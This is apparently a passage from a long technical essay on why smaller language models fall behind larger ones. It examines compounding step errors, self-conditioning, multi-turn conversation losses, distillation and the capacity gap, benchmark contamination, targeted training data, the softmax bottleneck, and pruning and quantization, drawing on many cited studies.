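The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 lose the most. Among the smaller models, training matters more than size. The two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models have the same architecture, but the one distilled from R1 loses about 13 points and the other 5. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 loses about as much as the 4-billion one. A small model's poor score on a combined task can therefore come partly from how its developer trained it to allocate its reasoning.

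### Layers as rounds of computation

Each layer of a language model can do many calculations at once, but it can't use results from later layers. For the question about John Boyne, the model has to find the author in one layer before it can use the name to find the birth year in a later one. Small models usually have fewer layers, and so fewer rounds of computation. Llama 3 has 16 layers at 1 billion parameters, 32 at 8 billion, 80 at 70 billion and 126 at 405 billion.

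Writing out its reasoning gives a model more rounds of computation, because each token it writes becomes part of its input and later tokens can build on the results already written. A 30-layer model that writes 100 tokens can carry out up to 3,000 rounds in sequence. A small model can therefore make up for having few layers, as long as it writes the right intermediate results.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's mathematical work on these limits to contrast two problems. A model of fixed depth can in principle add up a list of numbers, however long the list is, because it can do the additions in parallel. But it probably needs more rounds of computation to multiply a chain of 2 × 2 matrices as the chain gets longer. Most theorists believe this, though no one has proved it.

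This theory sets an upper limit on what a model of a given depth can compute, but trained models fail well below that limit. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add the numbers for several of the words without writing out any steps. DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about 1 trillion, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. None of the models could multiply even two matrices without written steps. The theory therefore can't by itself explain why one model does worse than another.

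Experiments can separate depth from size by holding the parameter count fixed. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) trained models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. At each size they tried many different numbers of layers, and when they added layers, they narrowed the feed-forward part of each one to keep the total the same. They trained the models further on tasks such as translating sentences into logical formulas, and tested them on new combinations of familiar words and structures.

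Deeper models did better on the new combinations, even when the researchers compared them at points in training where the models predicted ordinary text equally well. But most of the benefit came from the first few layers, and on three of the four tasks accuracy levelled off at between 2 and 6 layers. Depth mainly helped with familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as an object when training had shown it only as a subject. Even the deepest models failed on new sentence structures.

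These models were tiny, and their tasks differed from a long calculation. If the result carries over to current small models, most already have more than enough layers. Khandelwal and Pavlick's results also count against a simple role for depth, since going from 80 layers to 126 didn't narrow the gap in Llama 3. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead relates the number of steps a model can handle reliably to its width. In four open models, the number of reasoning steps at which accuracy falls to 50% is about 0.314 times the square root of the width, which would be 20 steps for a width of 4,096 and 28 for 8,192. Four models are too few to establish such a rule, and wider models usually have more layers too.

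### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model completes each with probability *p*, and every step must be right. The chance of completing the task is *p*ⁿ. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find the number of steps H at which the chance falls to a chosen level *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, H is about 69 steps if *p* is 99% and 23 steps if *p* is 97%. The next table shows how these two models do on longer tasks.

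| Steps | Per-step success 99% | Per-step success 97% | Points lost | Relative loss | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 2 | 2% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 73.7% | 17 | 18% | 1.21 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 21.8% | 39 | 64% | 1.70 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 4.8% | 32 | 87% | 2.45 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 0.2% | 13 | 98% | 4.22 |

A two-point drop in per-step accuracy, which few people would notice on a short test, becomes a 39-point drop over 50 steps. The drop in log-odds hardly changes over the first 10 steps and then grows. Long tasks therefore behave like steeper items in item response theory, where the same gap in ability produces a larger shift in log-odds.

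The formula assumes that a model's chance of success is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds for real tasks. If earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, the model will do worse than the formula predicts, and if it corrects some of them, it will do better. Tasks also vary in difficulty. A model that averages 97% per step over easy and hard tasks will complete more long tasks than the formula predicts, because it almost always completes the easy ones.

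*R-Horizon* (2025) tested the multiplication rule on reasoning models by chaining up to 16 mathematics problems. Each problem after the first needed the previous answer, and a chain counted as correct only if every answer was right. Each prediction in the table is the score on single problems raised to the power of the number of problems in the chain.

| Model and test | Single problems | Problems per chain | Predicted | Actual |
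|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, MATH | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, MATH | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model falls far below the prediction. When the chain grows to 16 problems, the 32-billion-parameter model from the same series loses 34.1 points less than the 7-billion-parameter model does. But DeepSeek-R1, their much larger teacher model, also completes only about half as many chains as predicted on AIME 2025. Qwen3-235B almost matches the prediction on one year's competition but misses it badly on the next year's.

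Most of the extra errors occurred inside individual problems, and few came from passing an answer to the next one. Models also spent too much of their reasoning on the early problems and often stopped before reaching the last. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on chains of four problems raised its score on chains of eight from 11.8% to 50.6%, not far below the 64% expected from its new single-problem score. Training on single problems lowered the chain score to 8.4%. A different training set could therefore fix much of the small model's shortfall without adding parameters.

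### Long tasks made of trivial steps

Chains of mathematics problems require a model to know some mathematics and decide how to proceed. Sinha and colleagues removed both requirements. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and answered without written reasoning.

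All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept a correct total for many more turns. Even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a correct total after 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%, so Qwen3-32B's success rate per turn must have dropped.

When the researchers tested the two parts of each step separately, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers over long runs and at adding pairs of numbers. They did slightly worse at keeping a running total of numbers they were given directly, and much worse when they also had to look the numbers up. Larger models therefore have an advantage that does not come from stored facts or difficult reasoning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large networks may contain several circuits for the same job, which would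 average out errors. But taking a majority vote over many answers from a smaller model gave only a small improvement.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the Qwen3 models on a much longer task. For each of 400 records in a ledger, the model had to number the record, add two integers, and report whether the record's code had appeared before. The models again answered without written reasoning, and their weights were stored at about 4 bits each. Serval ran 20 episodes with each model and counted errors in spotting repeated codes after step 173.

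| Model | Errors per step after step 173 | Episodes with no such error after step 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.16% | 14 of 20 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.046% | 18 of 20 |

On a per-step test, the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models would have scored 98.7% and 99.95%, yet the 8-billion model never got through the rest of the ledger without an error of this kind. Size didn't help with every part of the task. The record number went wrong in 14 of 20 episodes at 4 billion parameters, in none at 8 or 14 billion, and in 2 at 32 billion. The largest model's episodes also tended to go wrong within the first 25 steps or not at all. A constant error rate wouldn't produce that pattern, but the pattern wasn't statistically significant under Serval's strictest correction.

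### How errors lead to more errors

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, a model's success rate could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, larger models did better on turn 100, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell in models of every size. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text may continue a history full of mistakes with another mistake. If so, models that predict text better could be more prone to self-conditioning. The effect was at least as strong in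 the larger models.

*The Deterministic Horizon* reports a similar result for GPT-4o. If the error rate per step were constant, a measure of agreement with the correct solution would decline as e^(−bd), where *d* is the number of steps. The data fit e^(−bd − cd²) better, with a positive *c*, so errors became more frequent as the reasoning went on.

Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the set-up deleted the reasoning from previous turns. Removing old turns from the prompt also helped models that didn't reason in writing. When each turn contained ten words instead of one, larger models still kept a correct total for longer than smaller ones, even with written reasoning.

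### Do small models recover less often?

Small models clearly make more mistakes. They may also be worse at correcting them, but none of these studies compares correction rates across sizes on the same task.

Serval tested whether the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 could recover from a counting error. At around step 100, he added 10 to the record number in the model's previous answer. In all 20 episodes, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When he put a reminder of the correct number before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20. The model could use the correct number when given it, but didn't work it out unaided, even though the prompt contained all the records it needed to count.

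Asking a model to check its work doesn't reliably help. Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the whole total on every turn before adding the next number. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of space for text sooner. Qwen3 models that already reasoned in writing hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check. In *R-Horizon*, models reviewed their reasoning, but usually only within the current problem. In more than half of the problems, they never went back to check an earlier one.

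*LEAD* (2026) concludes from long puzzles made of simple moves that larger models make fewer errors per step, but that their errors still compound. This also seems the best interpretation of the other experiments. A larger model can go further before its first mistake, but there is little evidence that it is better at correcting one.

### Large models fail in conversation too

In ordinary use, people often give instructions a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. They split one word problem into five messages, beginning with a question about how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages gave how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants, and how many melt. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

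Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and database queries. The models scored about 90% when they received the full instruction at once and about 65% when it arrived in pieces. Laban and Hayashi also give the average loss as 39%. Every model did much worse with the instruction in pieces, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models then available.

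The conversations failed in much the same way as the long calculations. Models guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early, and kept relying on it after new information had contradicted it. Most of the loss came from inconsistency between repeated runs of the same conversation, and the best results fell only slightly. Stronger models were more consistent when given complete instructions, but they lost that advantage in conversation, where all the models were very inconsistent.

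*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with medical questions. The researchers gave 17 models the possible answers one at a time instead of all together. Average losses reached 30%, and some models lost 65%.

Large models also make more errors as chains of deduction get longer. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could infer that A and C belong together when told that A belongs with B and B with C. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without long written reasoning, failed badly as the problems grew. DeepSeek-R1 stayed below 1% error, though its error rate rose with the length of the chain.

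The newest models have the same difficulty on harder tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to trigger the next. At 13 stages, scores for GPT-6 Astra, and for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's coding tool, fell to about a fifth of their level on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked in OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model can affect the score as much as the model does.

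*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. When scientific conversations covered four fields instead of one, the share of successful sessions fell from 38.7% to 27.1% for large models and from 32.3% to 25.9% for small ones. The larger fall for large models means little, because the two groups score so similarly on this test. On single-field sessions, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters even beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30.6% to 26.9%.

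Language models can complete some long dependent tasks that leave no room for error. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model used 196 dependent tool calls to compute an MD5 checksum, in which one wrong bit ruins the result. To have a 50% chance of completing that many steps without an error, a model must get each step right 99.65% of the time. The researchers made the arithmetic more reliable by having the model repeat each basic operation and comparing the answers.

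### Agent and long-text tests

Compounding errors are consistent with the large drops on some agent tests, where a model acts over many steps. We can also use the formula to check whether the number of steps explains why some agent tests show much larger drops than others. If a larger model scores *a* and a smaller one scores *b* on a task with *n* steps, then ln(*b*)/ln(*a*) is roughly the smaller model's error rate per step divided by the larger model's, because *n* cancels out. If the tests differed only in length, this ratio would be the same on all of them for a given pair of models.

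| Pair | Test | Ratio of error rates per step |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b and 20b | SWE-bench Verified | 1.1 |
| | Tau-Bench Retail | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B and 26B-A4B | Tau2 retail | 1.1 |
| | Terminal Bench Hard | 1.9 |
| | Tau2 telecom | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | FrontierCode | 1.2 |
| | OSWorld | 1.8 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 2.7 |

The ratio varies by a factor of two or more for two of the three pairs. A small weakness at each step lowers the chance of success more on longer tasks, but the smaller models must also be relatively weaker at the individual steps of some tests, or less able to fix their mistakes there. A programmer can run the code and see that a bug fix didn't work, but an agent that misunderstands a customer's phone fault may get no such signal, which could be one reason for the telecom result.

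Self-conditioning also appears in agent work. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks. Agents had fallen into repeating earlier mistakes in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (shopping), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home). These figures are rough because people can often disagree about which step of an agent's work was wrong.

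Among the long-text tests, GraphWalks fits this account best. The model has to trace a path through a network, one lookup after another, and Google DeepMind ran the test without written reasoning. On RULER, where the model mainly has to find separate items, Gemma 4's E4B scores 95.2% at 32,000 tokens and the E2B scores 83.0%. If a GraphWalks question took 15 lookups at those success rates, the two models would score 48% and 6%. Their actual scores are 50.9% and 4.1%. However, the figure of 15 was chosen to fit these two models, and the same calculation gives 61% for the 31B, which actually scores 82.3%. Still, errors compounding across lookups are a plausible reason why a model that finds most single items in a long text can fail almost completely when each lookup depends on the last.

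## How training data and distillation decide which skills a small model learns

Two small models of the same size can have very different strengths if their developers trained them on different text. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. A skill that helps on every page lowers the average loss far more than one that helps once in a million pages, so a model usually learns the common skill first. If a small model runs out of capacity sooner than a large one, the skills it lacks should mostly be rare ones.

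### The quantization model of scaling

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a formula. They call each indivisible skill or piece of knowledge a quantum. "Quantization" here means that knowledge comes in separate pieces. It is unrelated to the quantization that stores a model's weights with fewer bits.

The theory assumes that a network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and that it learns the most often used quanta first. It also assumes that their use follows a power law. If *k* is a quantum's rank, the share of predictions that need it is

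p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and the zeta function, ζ, makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, every prediction needs exactly one quantum. Its loss is *b* before the network learns that quantum and *a* afterwards. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of about

L = a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the network's size. The part of the loss above *a* then shrinks as a power of size, with exponent α. Researchers find curves of this shape, called scaling laws, when they train models of many sizes.

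For Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083. At that value, cutting a model's size to a tenth raises the loss above *a* by only 21%. Suppose the larger model has learned 10 million quanta and the smaller one 1 million. By the formula, the larger model lacks the quantum it needs for 25% of predictions and the smaller one for 30%, so they would perform similarly on ordinary text. But on a test that needs only quanta ranked between 1 million and 10 million, the larger model would answer everything correctly and the smaller one would answer nothing correctly. The same thing happens with rare facts, and this theory extends the pattern to skills such as grammatical rules and arithmetic procedures.

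A developer can change the ranking by changing the training text. In the theory, a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, so it doesn't learn rare quanta until the text is long enough to contain that many. Adding a lot of mathematics makes mathematical skills more common in the text and moves them up the ranking. That could be why small models have become so good at competition problems while still missing obscure facts.

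#### How well the theory holds up

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network received 100 bits and had to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. The positions differed between subtasks, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. As networks grew, each subtask went quite abruptly from unsolved to solved, while the average loss fell smoothly.

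Real language models fit the theory less closely. In the Pythia models, predictions of a few tokens improved suddenly at one model size, but predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens requires several quanta. They concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process without quanta.

They also looked for individual quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so a wide range of slopes would have been consistent with the theory.

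Later work has mostly questioned the assumption that quanta are independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill triggers learning the next. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta found by researchers often don't match any skill a person would recognize, and that the theory leaves out how skills build on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that other researchers have seen language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A small model might therefore lack a fairly common skill because it never learned one of that skill's parts.

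*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a version of the theory in which the number of parameters and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many quanta a model learns, so increasing model size helps less when unique text is scarce. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the theory to let some skills take up more parameters than others, so even a common skill could take up a large share of a small model's parameters.

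The gpt-oss scores in other languages only partly support the idea that small models lose more in rarer languages. Yoruba and Swahili, which have the largest drops, are scarce on the web, but Hindi, which has the smallest drop, is also much rarer online than French.

### What a student learns from its teacher

In distillation from a teacher's probabilities, the student's loss at each position is

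−Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for token *i* and sᵢ is the student's. The probabilities carry more information than the actual next token would, because they include the alternatives that the teacher considered plausible.

Training minimizes the student's average error over the prompts the developer chose, whether the student learns from the teacher's probabilities or from its written answers. A student too small to match its teacher on every prompt can lower that average most by matching it on common kinds of prompt. If the data contain no prompts of a certain kind, training doesn't correct the student's mistakes on them, however good the teacher is.

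#### Copying the style without the facts

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that training a model on another model's answers can produce misleading results. They trained early open models on ChatGPT's answers, using either a broad mix of conversations that people had posted online or about 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best broadly trained model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

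The next table gives the scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Imitation data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad mix made both models worse at recalling facts, while training on the factual questions closed more than half of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT. The models also picked up ChatGPT's style. Before training, they wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

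Training on 6,000 questions probably taught the models to give short answers using facts they had already stored. I doubt it taught them many of the facts on the test. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so some of the loss after broad training may also come from wordier answers. But the broadly trained models didn't improve on MMLU or programming either, so wordiness isn't the whole explanation.

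The imitation data in this study was only about a thousandth the size of the models' original training text. Distillation has since worked much better in areas that the data cover well. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student, for example, does well on single mathematics problems, but its performance drops unusually sharply when a prompt contains several questions. This could be because it learned to imitate R1 mainly on single questions, although the experiments on combined prompts didn't test this explanation.

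#### When a better teacher doesn't help

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested whether small students can learn from solutions written by strong teachers. They trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 MATH problems and averaged each student's scores over five mathematics tests. In one comparison, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote long solutions with much checking and backtracking and the other wrote short ones. In the other comparison, one teacher had 72 billion parameters and the other had 3 billion. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 students.

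| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, while larger ones did better with long solutions. Among the Llama students, the change came in the same range, between 3 and 8 billion. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, students of up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from a larger teacher, but only the three smallest students did worse with one, and both 3-billion students did slightly better.

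Some of these differences are noisy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 3.1 points lower after training on long solutions than after training on short ones, but 1.3 of those points come from solving two fewer AIME problems. It scored highest, 45.9, when a fifth of the solutions were long and the rest short. A 1.5-billion-parameter student already specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size, so earlier training matters as well as capacity.

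Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the same problem with models that they trained from scratch on web text. Their students and teachers had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and they used up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted this formula for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α′ + B/D^β′)^γ′

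L_T is the teacher's loss, N the student's size and D the number of tokens used in distillation. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of text. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The first term is the teacher's loss, and the long product is the loss added because the student copies the teacher imperfectly. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Past some point, the second term rises by more than the first falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

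The formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. The teacher's size doesn't appear in it, because two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students whatever their sizes. This corrects the idea in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), which proposed choosing the teacher's size based on the student's.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training matches distillation if the student gets enough text or computation, and that this happens sooner for smaller students. Distillation saves effort when a teacher already exists and the training budget is modest. These results concern average loss on web text, though, and a student could match its teacher's average while completely lacking a rare skill.

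### Leaked questions and training for the test

Leaked test questions could also make small models' drops look uneven, by inflating their scores on popular tests. Many benchmarks' questions and answers are on the web, so they can end up in the training text. A small model that had memorized them would score nearly as well as its larger relative on those tests and fall behind on others. Leakage could explain the pattern only if it helped small models more than large ones.

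Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked this with 1,205 new problems, written by people in the style of GSM8K and kept private. The new set, GSM1k, seems to be no harder than GSM8K. People solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

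The table compares smaller and larger models from three families. The last column shows results on the same test when the prompt's worked examples didn't come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Points lost | Points lost, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
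| Yi 34B Chat | 68.5 | 65.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

In Llama 3 and Yi, the smaller model loses more on the new GSM1k questions, while in Gemma the larger one does. Even the Llama difference is not clear-cut. The gap between its two sizes widens from 16 points on GSM8K to 21 on GSM1k, but in log-odds it only goes from 1.25 to 1.40, an increase smaller than its standard error of about 0.16. Most of the 8-billion-parameter model's loss also disappears with the other prompt. At worst, inflated GSM8K scores made the 21-point gap look about 5 points smaller.

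Leaked questions probably don't account for all of the inflation either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K questions, which tends to be higher if the model was trained on them. Models that gave the questions a higher probability tended to lose more on GSM1k. But a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and extra math training lost 7.2 points, though the probability it gave wasn't especially high. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their published training data and lost very little. Developers can also raise a score by training on similar problems, or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the test.

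An inflated score can still reflect real skill. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them, not far behind a Llama 2 model with more than 25 times as many parameters.

#### Newer checks

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the scores of 47 models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. Rewording hardly changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. The method does detect heavy leakage, since a model that researchers deliberately trained on the GSM8K test fell 17 places. Among public models, a Qwen1.5 model with 110 billion parameters showed the largest sign of leakage, a 16-point advantage on the original GSM8K questions. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and Xiao and Cheng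 don't report results by size.

Smaller checks don't show a consistent disadvantage for small models. *ConStat* (2024) found signs of contamination in Qwen1.5 models with 4 billion to 110 billion parameters. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and measured how often models made logic errors. The rate rose by 6 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and by about 1 point for GPT-4o, but fell by 2 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

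*DCR* (2025) even reports a larger correction for the larger model. It lowers Qwen2.5's GSM8K score from 50.7% to 37.0% at 3 billion parameters and from 59.5% to 38.0% at 7 billion. But it does this by multiplying each score by one minus an estimated contamination rate, which assumes the model would fail that share of the problems it now solves if it hadn't seen them. The GSM1k results make this assumption doubtful.

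Leakage also fits poorly with the gpt-oss results on SWE-bench Verified. The smaller model nearly ties with the larger one at high reasoning effort but not at low effort. If it had memorized the bug fixes, it should have stayed fairly close to the larger model at low effort too.

### A tiny model that beat a 70-billion-parameter one

Training aimed at a particular skill can matter more than a very large difference in size. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) uses BLiMP, a test of English grammar with 67 kinds of sentence pair. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. One kind includes pairs like "It's himself that the painter blamed" and "It's himself that blamed the painter", where only the first is grammatical.

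The researchers trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch, making 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text. They then trained it again after replacing 1% of the text with documents written by a larger model. These documents contained about 3,000 sentences with the construction the researchers wanted to teach.

| Model | "Himself" sentences | All 67 kinds |
|---|---|---|
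| GPT-2, 124 million | 37.2% | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 124 million, with targeted text | 78.9% | – |
| GPT-2, 124 million, with 100 times as much web text | 36.2% | 80.1% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 55.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 49.6% | 84.2% |

With the targeted text, the small model beat Llama 3 70B by 29 points on these sentences. Even 30 example sentences, each seen 20 times, raised its score to 72.3%. A hundred times as much ordinary web text didn't help, and a larger network only raised the score to about chance. Generated text without the construction raised the score only to 44.7%, so the improvement came mainly from the examples of the construction.

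The same method raised the small model's scores on eight of the nine constructions where it had scored below chance, though two of the eight stayed below 50%. Its score fell slightly on the ninth, another rule about words like "himself". Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that this rule requires the model to connect words that are far apart while ignoring a misleading noun nearby.

This is strong evidence that a small network can learn a rule that ordinary text rarely teaches. But the researchers wrote their instructions from the sentence patterns that BLiMP uses, so they were clearly training for the test, and the model may have learned to prefer a certain word order without learning the general rule. Llama 3 70B is also still much better than the small model at English grammar overall. A developer could use targeted data to repair a specific weakness in a small model, but would first have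 to find it, and there may be thousands of others.

### Are small models too narrow?

A competing explanation is that small models are too narrow. Before predicting a token, a model summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers called a hidden vector, whose length is the model's width. The last step turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The smallest GPT-2 computes 50,257 scores from 768 numbers, so it can't set each score independently. If the correct predictions vary in more ways than 768 numbers can express, the model will get some of them wrong however well its earlier layers process the text. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns the scores into probabilities.

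Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured when the limit starts to worsen predictions. They took larger trained models, froze everything but the last step, and retrained that step while limiting how many independent directions it could use. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 directions, regardless of model size. In a separate analysis of word sequences, an approximation with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000.

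They connect this limit with an odd decline in the smallest Pythia models, those with up to 410 million parameters. The loss of these models began to rise again late in training, when the last step of their computation had started to rely heavily on a few directions. By the end of training, the 160-million-parameter model's accuracy had fallen from its peak by 6.2 points on a set of science questions and by 2.4 points on a test of choosing the right ending for a story. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't prove that the narrow vectors caused the decline.

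The theory doesn't predict which task scores should drop most. Godey and colleagues suspect that the remaining directions mainly reflect how common each token is, which might make performance on rare words drop first, but they didn't test this. Most of today's small models are also wide enough to avoid the worst of the problem. Even the narrowed version of Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 3,072, well above the threshold of 1,000. The GPT-2 model in the grammar study is below the threshold, with a width of 768, yet it learned the "himself" sentences from a few dozen examples.

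## What pruning and quantization show about the same model made smaller

Two models of different sizes usually also differ in their training, which makes the causes discussed so far hard to separate. Compression avoids this problem because the original and the compressed copy share their training. If the copy loses a lot on one test and little on another, different training data can't be the reason.

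### How one-shot pruning and quantization work

One-shot pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero in a single pass, without retraining. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda also runs sample text, known as calibration data, through the model. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the typical size of its input, so it can keep a small weight that receives large inputs.

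Quantization rounds each weight to one of a fixed number of values, 16 with 4 bits or 256 with 8 bits. If the weights in a group range from −0.8 to 0.7, the 4-bit values can be 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The 8-bit values can be about 0.006 apart, so the rounding errors are much smaller. Of the three 4-bit methods that come up repeatedly below, GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to make up for errors in those it has already rounded, AWQ protects the weights that matter most on the calibration data, and NF4 uses unevenly spaced values and no calibration data.

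### Answers that change while the score stays put

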